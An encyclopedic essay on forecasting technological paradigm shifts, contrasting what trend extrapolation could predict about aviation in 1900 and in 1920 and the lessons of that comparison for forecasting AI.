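# Forecasting technological paradigm shifts: the airplane comparison of 1900 and 1920, and its limits for AI

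## Trend extrapolation and what a paradigm shift does to it

Trend extrapolation forecasts technology by plotting past measurements of some quantity, fitting a curve to them and continuing the curve. In a common comparison, the method fails in 1900 but works fairly well in 1920. A forecaster in 1900 had decades of figures for steamships, trains and balloons. Extending them gave faster ships, faster trains and higher balloons, but no airplanes, because the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. By 1920 there was a short record of aircraft speed, range and engine power, and extending it would have given a reasonable picture of the next few decades of aviation. The comparison interests forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because they also extend measured trends, and they disagree about whether human-level AI lies further along the present curves or depends on something not yet invented.

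At least one real forecast from about 1900 fits the pattern. In the *Ladies' Home Journal*, John Elfreth Watkins Jr. predicted what the world would be like a century later. According to Mind Matters' *What Goes Right and Wrong When We Predict a High-Tech Future* (2020), he saw little commercial future for the airplane and favoured dirigibles and electrified ships. He could imagine other large changes, such as a husband in mid-Atlantic talking with his wife in Chicago. But Watkins was giving opinions, not fitting curves, so his article is an anecdote and hardly tests extrapolation.

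The evidence for 1920 is better. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected long historical records of technological progress to judge whether AI is likely to advance in jumps. Of the flight airspeed records it lists from 1903 to 1976, only one, set by the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956, was more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. A forecaster in 1965 would probably have done worse than one in 1920, despite having more aviation history to extrapolate from. An essayist at Econlib, an economics website, recalls that transport had advanced dramatically in the decades before the 1960s, and that it was easy, but wrong, to extend those trends into the twenty-first century.

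### How an extrapolation works

A forecaster first needs a metric, a measured quantity that can be graphed over time, such as speed in knots or dollars per watt. Almost any technology has many. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight for the cotton gin alone, including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injured workers. A new machine may change some metrics more than others, and some not at all.

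An extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor. If a quantity has grown from 100 to 200 over the past ten years, a linear trend predicts 300 in ten years and 500 in thirty, while an exponential trend predicts 400 and 1,600. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to treat a curve as linear if it does not bend upwards, to lean towards an exponential in doubtful cases, and not to look for better-fitting shapes. Some apparent breaks in a trend result from the choice of curve. For example, AI Impacts counts eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but none when the trend is a hyperbola, which eventually steepens faster than any exponential.

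The forecaster then estimates the rate of change and runs it forward. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the exponential case for the unit cost of a technology as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(0) is the starting cost and μ the yearly rate of change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The logarithm of the cost then follows a straight line with slope μ. Their forecast does not simply prolong that line. It starts from the latest observed cost and adds the estimated slope for each year ahead, because they treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift: an unexpectedly good year shifts the whole future path and does not fade away. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the likely error grows with the distance of the forecast even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

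Trend extrapolation assumes that each technology will keep to its own rate of change, whether or not it is improving. A watt of solar module capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 to 2013 the cost fell by about 10% a year, halving roughly every six and a half years. The price of coal, by contrast, fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term direction, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

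How far back to look is also a matter of judgement. If a metric stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, AI Impacts might estimate the trend for a data point in 1992 using only the years since 1967. Averaging over all the years since 1900 would give a much slower rate.

### Why it often succeeds

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which meant forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from dates in the past, using only the data available at the time. Trends did break in several of the series, but Farmer and Lafond found the breaks neither large enough nor common enough to ruin the forecasts, and the sizes of the errors matched what their formula predicted. This result is encouraging for a forecaster in 1920 but helps one in 1900 much less. Every technology in the sample already existed and had a cost history, and this kind of hindcast cannot test forecasts about a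 machine that nobody has built.

A forecast of a metric is also narrower than a forecast of the future. Predicting what people will do with a technology takes assumptions beyond the trend itself, and if those assumptions fail, I would not count that against the extrapolation. Luu graded the published predictions of several futurists and put the accuracy of Patrick Dixon, who relied on extending existing trends, at 10%, but still judged him better on the big picture than any other futurist in the group.

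The usual explanation for such steady rates relies on the idea of a paradigm. Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher and historian of science, argued in 1962 that science advances through long periods of cumulative work within a shared framework, interrupted by revolutions that replace the framework. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). There, a paradigm is a shared way of solving a technical problem, within which improvements accumulate. A paradigm shift replaces one paradigm with another that works on a different principle, as when jet engines took over from propellers.

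Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe how a paradigm keeps progress on a course. Engineers in a field share a view of what users want, which obstacles matter and which methods are likely to overcome them, so many firms work in much the same direction and learn from one another. Aircraft followed two such courses, one civilian and one military. In each, the trade-offs between horsepower, takeoff weight, cruising speed, wing loading and range formed roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Analysts have generally found similar patterns wherever they plotted the data. But Dosi and Nelson warn that even when a course is regular, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of how long the next step will take or what it will cost. They associate the major discontinuities with changes of paradigm.

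The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the same limit more generally: extrapolation assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past, and it becomes harder to do well if the forces that drove the trend change substantially. A paradigm shift changes those forces substantially.

### S-curves and envelope curves

Progress within one paradigm often follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens as engineers run into the limits of the approach. The National Research Council describes how forecasters fit such curves to judge when a product is nearing maturity and a new technology is likely to replace it. In 1900 such a fit might have suggested that steamships had little speed left to gain, but it would have contained no information about airplanes.

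Even the timing is hard to get from early data. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

with a ceiling K, a growth rate r and a midpoint m, the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula reduces to K · e^(r(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. Early data can fix r, but they cannot separate K from m, because a low ceiling soon and a high ceiling later produce nearly the same points. When y stands at a tenth of the ceiling, the exponential is only 11% above the logistic; at the midpoint it is twice as high. LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* carries the corresponding warning, that an exponential looks just like the early stages of a logistic curve and that no real exponential goes on for ever.

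This warning is of little use without some idea of where a trend's limit is, and people who take it to heart often expect the trend to level off too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects such mistakes, including United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off, and yearly forecasts that showed solar deployment flattening while the real figures kept climbing. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, reports that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to decarbonisation, and identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves.

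When one paradigm follows another, the forecaster can also plot the best performance at each date, whichever paradigm produced it. The result is an envelope curve. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* describes it geometrically as a curve that touches the successive S-curves of technologies with the same benefits. Astral Codex Ten interprets the airspeed record this way, as three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each generation to its limits and then replaced it, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

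Extending an envelope curve assumes that another paradigm will arrive roughly on schedule, though the forecaster doesn't need to know what it will be. In aviation, this assumption held for half a century and then failed. It would not have helped a forecaster in 1900 either. The AI Impacts series for the fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic already covers both sail and steam, yet the first non-stop flight was more than a century ahead of the trend.

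### Three effects on a forecast

Some paradigm shifts do not disrupt the trend in a metric. Cable builders changed from copper to optical fibre around 1980, yet AI Impacts finds that total transatlantic bandwidth never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1956 and 2018. A forecaster who knew nothing about fibre could have extended the bandwidth trend without much error. Other shifts can upset a forecast by causing a sudden jump in the metric, changing the slope of its trend, or creating a capability that no existing metric measured.

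A discontinuity is progress far ahead of the past trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts explains the calculation with an invented example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since 5 years have actually passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. For a linear trend, in general:

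discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly growth − years elapsed

AI Impacts treats a discontinuity of more than ten years as worth reporting and one of at least a hundred years as large. The subtraction at the end excludes catching up, so a metric that stays flat for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once scores zero.

The unit depends as much on how slow past progress was as on the size of the jump. Had the same metric been growing by 20 units a year, the leap from 600 to 800 would have been worth 10 years of progress, and the discontinuity only 5. The shape of the trend matters less in this instance. If the metric had grown exponentially to 600, by a third of a percent a year, the discontinuity would be about 81 years. With a longer history and a more sharply bending curve, different trend shapes can give very different results. According to AI Impacts, the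 *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the nineteenth century, was around 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential trend for ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic one.

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a discontinuity. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled vehicles appeared, and by 164 miles per hour each year soon afterwards. Yet AI Impacts finds that no land speed record came more than ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn through all the records.

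In the long run, a change of slope makes the old forecast more wrong than a single jump does. If growth in the invented example returns to 2 units a year after the jump to 800, the old forecast stays 190 units too low. If there is no jump but growth rises from 2 units a year to 20, the old forecast is 90 units too low after five years and 360 after twenty, and the gap keeps widening. At the first surprising point, nobody can tell which of these is happening. AI Impacts generally waits for a second surprise in a row before it treats the faster rate as the new trend. That is sensible for a historian, but the delay hurts somebody who has to plan.

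The remaining effect is that the forecaster has no curve to correct. In 1900 there was no series of airplane speeds. The one that AI Impacts uses begins in 1903, and under its rules a point with fewer than two predecessors cannot count as a discontinuity, since there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The arrival of the airplane therefore appears as a jump in the record of Atlantic crossings, which people had been timing for centuries, but not in the record of airspeed. Even that jump came only in 1919, sixteen years after the first flight. A new paradigm can show up in a metric tied to a purpose, such as crossing an ocean, because that metric, unlike one tied to a machine, has data from before the machine existed.

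A milder form of the same problem arises when a metric can still be measured but matters less. Dosi and Nelson give the example of electronic components. Engineers who worked with thermionic valves, the glass tubes of early electronics, cared about heat loss, vacuum quality, miniaturization and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss became less relevant and miniaturization far more important. Even a perfect extrapolation of heat loss in valves would have predicted something that engineers had largely stopped caring about.

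Where no useful metric exists, a forecaster can still consider what the task requires. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) contrasts extrapolating AI capabilities from their past rate of change with reasoning from factors such as the human brain's resource use, the supply of training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has done a task well. The second approach gives a first-principles estimate, a forecast based on physical or computational requirements instead of past performance. For a flying machine in 1900, these requirements concerned lift, weight and engine power.

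## Powered flight: what could be forecast in 1900 and in 1920

Nobody had flown an airplane by 1900, but inventors had worked on the problem for a century. They had produced a workable design, measurements of lift and drag, a record of glides, and a few unmanned machines that had flown under their own power. A forecaster could have plotted hardly any of this as a trend.

### The evidence in 1900

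The design came from George Cayley, who in 1799 sketched an aircraft with a fixed, curved wing and a separate tail. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, credits him with the then-revolutionary principle that one part of the machine should hold it up and another should push it along. A bird's wings do both. Separating the two jobs let inventors stop imitating flapping and look for a wing that would carry the weight, leaving propulsion to something else, such as a propeller. Alphonse Pénaud later flew a small model built on Cayley's plan and powered by twisted rubber.

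Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, produced the first systematic data on the lift and drag of different wing shapes. He concluded that nobody could build a successful airplane without learning to fly, and he made many straight glides before a crash killed him in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered aircraft. *Scientific American* wrote in 1904 that the aircraft had made several flights of over half a mile each. *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025), a blog post that reprints the passage, praises the engineering but calls steam a dead end for aviation.

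Anyone could catch up on the subject by reading *Progress in Flying Machines*, an 1894 survey by the American engineer Octave Chanute, but few engineers wanted to. When Chanute introduced the Chicago lecture that became Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), he said that his profession had until recently "fought shy" of the subject. So the long record of failure partly reflected how few engineers had tried.

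According to Culick, recent progress in internal combustion and lightweight steam engines had practically solved the problem of power by the end of the nineteenth century.

A forecaster who looked into heavier-than-air flight itself could have seen powered models progress from a rubber-driven toy to a steam aircraft that flew half a mile. These were too few data points to establish a trend, but they made it hard to argue that mechanical flight was physically impossible.

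### The forecasts of 1901 to 1903

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, made the most careful of the pessimistic forecasts. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), he predicted that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He reasoned from a scaling law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machines would fly first, and that one able to carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

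The law is correct for machines of the same shape, but lift also rises with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can carry its own weight if it flies about 1.4 times as fast. Flying faster takes more power per pound, so size does make flight harder, but this does not rule out a machine big enough to carry a person. Newcomb never calculated how much power such a machine would need.

Newcomb knew that speed mattered. In a later book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he accepted that a plane ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet a second to carry a man. He worried about landing, because a machine held up by its speed would drop once it slowed down. But Lilienthal had already landed safely from many glides without an engine.

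Newcomb also argued from history. He thought that people almost never solved a problem on which their predecessors had worked in vain unless they discovered some entirely new agency. In his view, a wise person in 1800 would have predicted flying machines for the coming century, but not the steamship, railway, telegraph or telephone. This argument relies on a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of comparable past cases, and it depends heavily on the choice of cases. One of Newcomb's was squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, but nobody had proved flight impossible, and birds could already fly. Newcomb replied that a bird does not have to carry a pilot. The Wrights, though, saw flying animals as a reason for hope. In a 1909 deposition reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur recalled that people had treated human flight as the "standard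 of impossibility", while he and his brother were impressed by how many thousands of different body structures managed to fly.

Newcomb was more open to the possibility of flight than his reputation for calling it impossible suggests. Today in Science History quotes his article of 22 October 1903, in which he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book, which reused most of that article, he said only that this was not impossible. He expected any success to come from a scientific discovery, and he was wrong about what engineers could do with steel, cloth and wire.

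The *New York Times* was more dismissive. Langley had built a machine to carry a pilot, but it fell into the Potomac River on its first trial. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, the newspaper's editorial of 9 October 1903, suggested that a machine that really flew might take "from one million to ten million years". The writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, or ten thousand if it had to grow wings first, and that a machine would take far longer because it could not try to fly. The editorial does not explain the extra factor of a thousand, and the number is probably best taken as a joke. The writer's serious point was that small errors in construction would always spoil an exact design. Langley's second trial failed in the same way as the first, according to Commonplace Facts (2022), but the Wrights flew 69 days after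 the editorial appeared.

Wilbur Wright knew far more about flight than Newcomb or the *Times*, and he was also wrong. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes his speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which he admitted telling Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". The number isn't very secure, because he was speaking from memory and other accounts differ. In one, Wilbur said he had predicted that flight would "not be within our lifetime", and Orville remembered the prediction as a thousand years. The reason for Wilbur's pessimism is clearer. The brothers' 1901 glider had disappointed them, and he compared their progress with the time and money they had spent and the distance still to go, which is close to extrapolating a trend from one bad season.

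Others doubted that flight would be useful. George Sutherland published a book of forecasts in 1901, and in a passage reprinted in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011), he rejected air transport because lifting goods takes much more power than moving them along the ground. Newcomb thought a Bostonian with wings would hardly reach New York faster or more cheaply than by train. Sutherland had a point about energy, but neither man allowed for how much passengers would pay for speed.

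The novelist H. G. Wells did better. In 1901 he expected a successful airplane before 1950. He was right, but the Wrights flew almost half a century before that limit. He also extrapolated ordinary transport trends. Turbine-driven warships had just reached 41 miles an hour, and he expected speeds of 50 or even 60 at sea within a few years.

### How much power an airplane needs

An engineer in 1900 could have gone further by making a first-principles estimate. In steady, level flight the lift equals the weight and the thrust equals the drag, so an aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 needs one pound of thrust for every eight pounds it weighs. Power is thrust multiplied by speed, and the propeller wastes some of what the engine supplies. Therefore:

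power = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Wrights did part of this calculation in a note of March 1903. They wanted 90 pounds of thrust at 24 miles an hour from 8.73 horsepower, which required propellers at least 66% efficient, according to a critical forum post, *The much celebrated 66% efficiency of the 1903 propellers not confirmed*. The critic points out that the Wrights needed this efficiency but had not measured it.

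The aircraft that flew in December, the Flyer, weighed about 750 pounds. A specification sheet, *1903 Wright Flyer*, gives 62.5 pounds for each horsepower of its engine, which comes to 750 pounds at 12 horsepower. Chanute, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, passed on similar figures from a French experimenter: 338 kilograms, or 745 pounds, and 12 horsepower. Dividing 750 pounds by the 90 pounds of thrust gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 8.33. Since 24 miles an hour is 35.2 feet per second, and one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second:

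power = (750 × 35.2) / (8.33 × 0.66 × 550) ≈ 8.7 horsepower

This agrees with the Wrights' figure because it uses their thrust and efficiency, so it doesn't test the method. A better check is the longest flight of 17 December 1903, which covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds, into a wind that the French experimenter put at 10 metres per second. That means the Flyer was moving through the air at about 32 miles an hour. At that speed, with the same lift-to-drag ratio and propellers, the formula gives just under 12 horsepower, almost exactly what the engine supplied. The match is partly luck, since a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 would raise the answer to 16. But no reasonable choice of numbers for a machine this good gives hundreds of horsepower.

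It was harder in 1900 to forecast how efficient the wings and propellers would be. If a forecaster had assumed a lift-to-drag ratio of 5 and propellers only 40% efficient, a 750-pound aircraft flying at 32 miles an hour would have needed about 32 horsepower. The Wrights' engine of 1905 weighed 240 pounds and gave 12 to 15 horsepower, or 16 to 20 pounds per horsepower, according to a visitor's letter in *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017), a digest of French press reports. At that rate a 32-horsepower engine would weigh between 510 and 640 pounds, leaving at most 240 pounds for the wings, frame and pilot, which is too little. An ordinary engine was enough for the Wrights because their wings and propellers were better than this forecaster assumed.

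The brothers made the same point in a letter to a French aviation journal in December 1905. They wrote that it was quite wrong to say a lack of light motors had prevented flight in the nineteenth century. They said a well-designed airplane could carry 30 kilograms (66 pounds) per horsepower at the normal speed of birds, so engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough. In January they added that their own engine was much heavier than French ones of equal power. Culick gives more credit to recent engines, but the two views are compatible, because better wings and propellers reduce the power an airplane needs and lighter engines make that power easier to supply.

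The 1905 aircraft shows how sharp the requirement is. It weighed 925 pounds, of which everything except the engine made up 685. If each horsepower lifts 66 pounds, and the engine weighs e pounds per horsepower, then:

power needed = 685 / (66 − e)

If the engine weighs 20 pounds per horsepower, the airplane needs about 15 horsepower. At 40 pounds it needs 26, and at 60 pounds it needs 114. At 66 pounds no engine is powerful enough, because the engine weighs as much as its power can lift. In practice the limit is lower, since a heavier engine also needs larger, heavier wings. This is a threshold effect, in which gradual progress on one property produces a sudden jump in another once the first reaches a minimum level. Engine weight can therefore fall for decades without making flight possible.

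A forecaster in 1900 who plotted engine weights against this requirement would have concluded that powered flight was feasible with existing or nearly existing engines. That forecast is much better than Newcomb's, but it still gives no date. If the Wrights were right about engines of the 1850s, someone using the same method might have expected an airplane at any time in the previous fifty years.

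### The missing requirement was control

The formula assumes an aircraft already flying straight and level, but nobody had learned to keep it there. An aircraft can rotate by pitching its nose up or down, rolling from side to side, or yawing left or right. Culick explains that inventors before the Wrights understood forward motion and the balance of lift against weight, but thought of rotation mainly as something a stable shape should prevent. He thinks only the Wrights recognised how much of the control problem remained.

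Lilienthal controlled his gliders by swinging his body. This worked while the glider stayed nearly level. American Heritage compares it to balancing a bicycle, because once the wings tipped beyond a certain point, even a large shift of weight could not bring them back. When Lilienthal needed strong control in pitch, the method failed and he died.

The Wrights began with control instead of an engine. From watching birds, Wilbur got the idea of controlling roll by twisting the wings so that one side produced more lift than the other. The operator would control pitch by tilting a smaller horizontal surface. In August 1899 Wilbur tested both on a kite with a five-foot span. In 1900 the brothers scaled it up to a glider with a span of about 17½ feet and 165 square feet of wing, enough to carry a pilot. Gliding was a cheap way to work on control, the hardest part, because the brothers could learn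 from a failed glide without risking an engine. Langley, whose models had flown well, went on to test a complete powered machine with a man aboard.

After the poor results of 1901, the Wrights used a wind tunnel to measure wing shapes themselves. A visitor to their house in 1905 reported that their experiments had revealed many errors in the rules others had established, though they thought highly of Lilienthal's work. McDaniel writes in *1903 Wright Propellers* that they concluded from tests in early 1903 that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle. They could therefore use their wing measurements to choose its cross-section. According to *Wright Flyer*, the resulting pair of 8½-foot propellers turned more slowly than the engine because Wilbur had calculated that slow blades gave more thrust.

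A forecaster who had studied Lilienthal's death might have listed control as a requirement, but there was no metric for it and no obvious way to judge how long a solution would take. Even the Wrights never wrote down the equations for rotation, according to Culick, and could not fully explain why their own aircraft was so unstable. Engineers who later built a replica of the 1903 Flyer could explain the instability, and one of them told the Los Angeles Times that it was "an absolute miracle" the brothers had got the Flyer up and down safely. Luck and persistence affected when the airplane was invented more than whether it was, since Culick is confident that somebody else would have succeeded if the Wrights had not.

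### From a weak start to rapid progress

The first airplane was a poor means of transport. Orville Wright's first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, less than the wingspan of many later airliners. *Sometimes it's useful to stop and think about what really fast progress* (2021), a blog post on the first decade of aviation, gives that figure and the 1909 and 1913 records below. The Wrights themselves supplied the 1905 distance.

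| Date | Distance flown | Other measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903, first flight | 37 m | 12 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, fourth flight | 260 m | 59 seconds |
| 5 October 1905 | 38 km | 38 minutes |
| Record at the end of 1909 | 234 km | altitude record 453 m |
| Record at the end of 1913 | 1,021 km | altitude record 6,120 m |

The distance flown grew almost 150-fold in the first 22 months. The 1905 machine could also bank, turn and fly figures of eight, and American Heritage counts it as the first practical powered airplane for that reason. The 1903 Flyer had barely managed powered flight, but after that, modest improvements in the machine and in the pilots' skill produced enormous gains in performance.

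Almost nobody could have plotted this progress as it happened. The Wrights flew near Dayton, Ohio, mostly out of sight. They stopped in October 1905, after a witness talked and a crowd arrived with cameras, and did not fly again until 1908. The French journal *L'Aérophile* accepted their claims in January 1906, but most French aviators did not. In America, *They Wouldn't Believe* cites Newcomb's arguments as one reason people dismissed the reports. A forecaster relying on public records in 1907 would have missed the two most informative years in the history of the technology.

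The doubts mostly ended on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew two circles over a racecourse at Le Mans in 1 minute 45 seconds. French aviators noticed that he needed only about 25 horsepower, while they wanted at least 50. His propellers turned at less than half the speed of theirs. Louis Blériot, one of the leading French pilots, conceded that the American machine was better for the moment, but predicted that others would soon equal and pass it, and expected progress that nobody could yet imagine. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (October 1908), a New Zealand newspaper article, contrasts Newcomb, who did not share the excitement, with a public that saw great practical progress in the air.

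From 1909 a forecaster had real data, such as the speeds of the Gordon Bennett race, whose winner averaged 75 km/h that year and 201 km/h in 1913. Vanity Fair's *Across the Atlantic Through the Air* (1913) already argued that a seaplane had a better chance of crossing the ocean than most airships. Sea, Land & Air (April 1918) reported that an airplane with several people aboard had flown from London to Constantinople and back, a journey of 4,000 miles.

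### A forecast from 1918

William Dinwiddie published a forecast in *The Century Magazine* in June 1918, a year before the first non-stop Atlantic flight. According to *A Crystal Ball*, a University of Houston radio essay by John Lienhard, Dinwiddie calculated that flying a million-pound airplane from New York to London at 100 miles an hour would take about 40,000 horsepower. That was equal to a hundred of the 400-horsepower Liberty engines then in service, but he was confident that engines ten times as powerful would soon arrive.

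Dinwiddie's assumptions were modest, as the formula for the Flyer shows. Flying a million pounds at 100 miles an hour with 40,000 horsepower implies that the lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by propeller efficiency is about 6.7. The Wrights' figures imply 5.5 for the Flyer, so Dinwiddie's aircraft needed to be only about a fifth better aerodynamically, though it was more than a thousand times as heavy. The corresponding calculation in 1900 was for a machine that nobody knew how to control, but by 1918 Dinwiddie could take control for granted and calculate how large an airplane might become.

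Much of Dinwiddie's forecast came true. As he expected, large, long-distance aircraft came to serve more of the public than private machines flying from home to office. He proposed wings without external struts, and wheels that folded away, a feature not yet in use. He also favoured the flying wing, an aircraft with no separate fuselage, which has reappeared only occasionally. He was eventually right about size. Lienhard notes that an Airbus now weighs more than a million pounds at take-off. But it flies five or six times as fast as Dinwiddie's airplane, has three times the range and uses ten times the power.

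Dinwiddie's main mistake was about speed. He saw streamlining as a way to save fuel, and he kept his airliner at 100 miles an hour, although racing pilots had flown faster in 1913. Lienhard attributes the error to the jet engine, saying that Dinwiddie reasoned carefully but had no way of anticipating it.

A cruder method, drawing a straight line through the two Gordon Bennett results, would have done better on this point. The line rises by about 31 km/h a year and reaches about 2,200 km/h in 1976, the last year of the airspeed records that AI Impacts examined. The real record by then was about 3,500 km/h, so the line gets within a factor of two without anyone having to foresee the jet. Two races are still a weak basis for a sixty-year forecast, and an exponential curve through the same points would have given an absurd 1,100 km/h by 1920. Dinwiddie understood airplanes far better than this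 method requires, but he reasoned from the engines he knew.

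## Atlantic crossings and speed records: one technology, two trend lines

In June 1919, a year after Dinwiddie published his forecast, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots (about 196 km/h). The flight was an enormous jump over earlier ocean crossings, but the Vimy's speed was ordinary compared with earlier airplanes, and slightly below that of the winner of the 1913 Gordon Bennett race.

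### The jump of 1919

Until 1919, ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic. For 1841 to 1909, AI Impacts takes its figures from the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the liner with the fastest crossing in regular service. Shipping companies competed for the title, and the record speed rose in small steps. Only the steamship *Oregon*, in 1884, was ten or more years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts puts Alcock and Brown's flight 351 years ahead. The rate of progress behind that number is easy to recover. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the liner record in 1909 was about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots. Ten years then passed before the flight, so for a linear trend:

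yearly growth = (106 − 26) / (351 + 10) ≈ 0.22 knots

At that rate, ships would have reached 106 knots in about 2270.

The size of the discontinuity in years depends heavily on the choice of trend. Liners sped up from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 0.3 knots a year. A straight line through those two points puts the 1919 flight about 260 years ahead of trend, while an exponential curve puts it about 95 years ahead. The method can also produce very large numbers for uninteresting reasons. AI Impacts gets 1,465 years for Columbus's second voyage, which was much faster than his first, and attributes this to chance, experience and his now knowing where he was going. Still, the 1919 flight was far ahead of any reasonable trend for steamships.

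The table shows the crossings since then that AI Impacts counts as discontinuities of more than ten years, with the 1909 liner for comparison. The last column gives the time needed to travel 3,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from New York to London, at the speed of each crossing.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) | Years ahead of trend | Hours for 3,000 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
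| 1909 | Fastest liner | 26 | under 10 | 115 |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 106 | 351 | 28 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 | 17 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 | 10 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile (weapons only) | about 10,000 | about 500 | 0.3 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 | 1.9 |

### Range as a threshold

The 1903 Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, the same speed as the fastest liner of 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even that lead is overstated, because it compares the Flyer's top speed over a short distance with a liner's average speed over thousands of miles.

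An airplane could not compete for the Atlantic crossing record until it could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew took more than ten days to cross in several stages, although their longest stage covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

While airplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, their speed rose from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919. That is 5 knots a year, more than twenty times the rate for ships, so the jump in crossing speed grew the longer the first flight across was delayed. If speed had risen steadily and airplanes had managed the distance in 1910, they would have crossed at about 61 knots, and the discontinuity would have been a little under 160 years. Each further year of waiting added more than 20 years to it. This is a threshold effect like the one for engine weight, except that the threshold here was a minimum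 range.

A forecaster at the end of 1913 could have predicted the jump. The distance record had risen from 234 km to 1,021 km in four years, and the crossing required about 2,575 km. Two records are weak evidence for a forecast, but a straight line through them reaches that distance in late 1921, and an exponential curve reaches it in mid-1916. The actual crossing came between those dates, even though the First World War had suspended the *Daily Mail*'s prize for it. Racing airplanes were already flying at about 108 knots in 1913, so the forecaster could also have predicted that the first airplane across would be about four times as fast as a liner.

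### The missile of 1957

Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was in a crewed vehicle, so the records for weapons and passengers were identical. They diverged in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's estimate, it cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that this jump equaled around 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

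A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range for a given speed comes from a launch at 45 degrees:

range = v² / g

where v is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile needs about 5,000 metres per second. Its horizontal speed is then about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. An airplane with enough fuel could have crossed the Atlantic at 30 miles an hour, but no ballistic missile could cross it slowly.

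AI Impacts uses the same reasoning to handle its uncertainty about the R-7's speed. For the discontinuity to be less than 100 years, the missile would have had to travel horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km.

Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have forecast this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds, and the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent was known from physics. Once rockets approached that speed, the delivery record was about to jump. The jump wasn't inevitable, since airplanes might have improved just as fast, but it followed from two trends a forecaster could in principle have measured.

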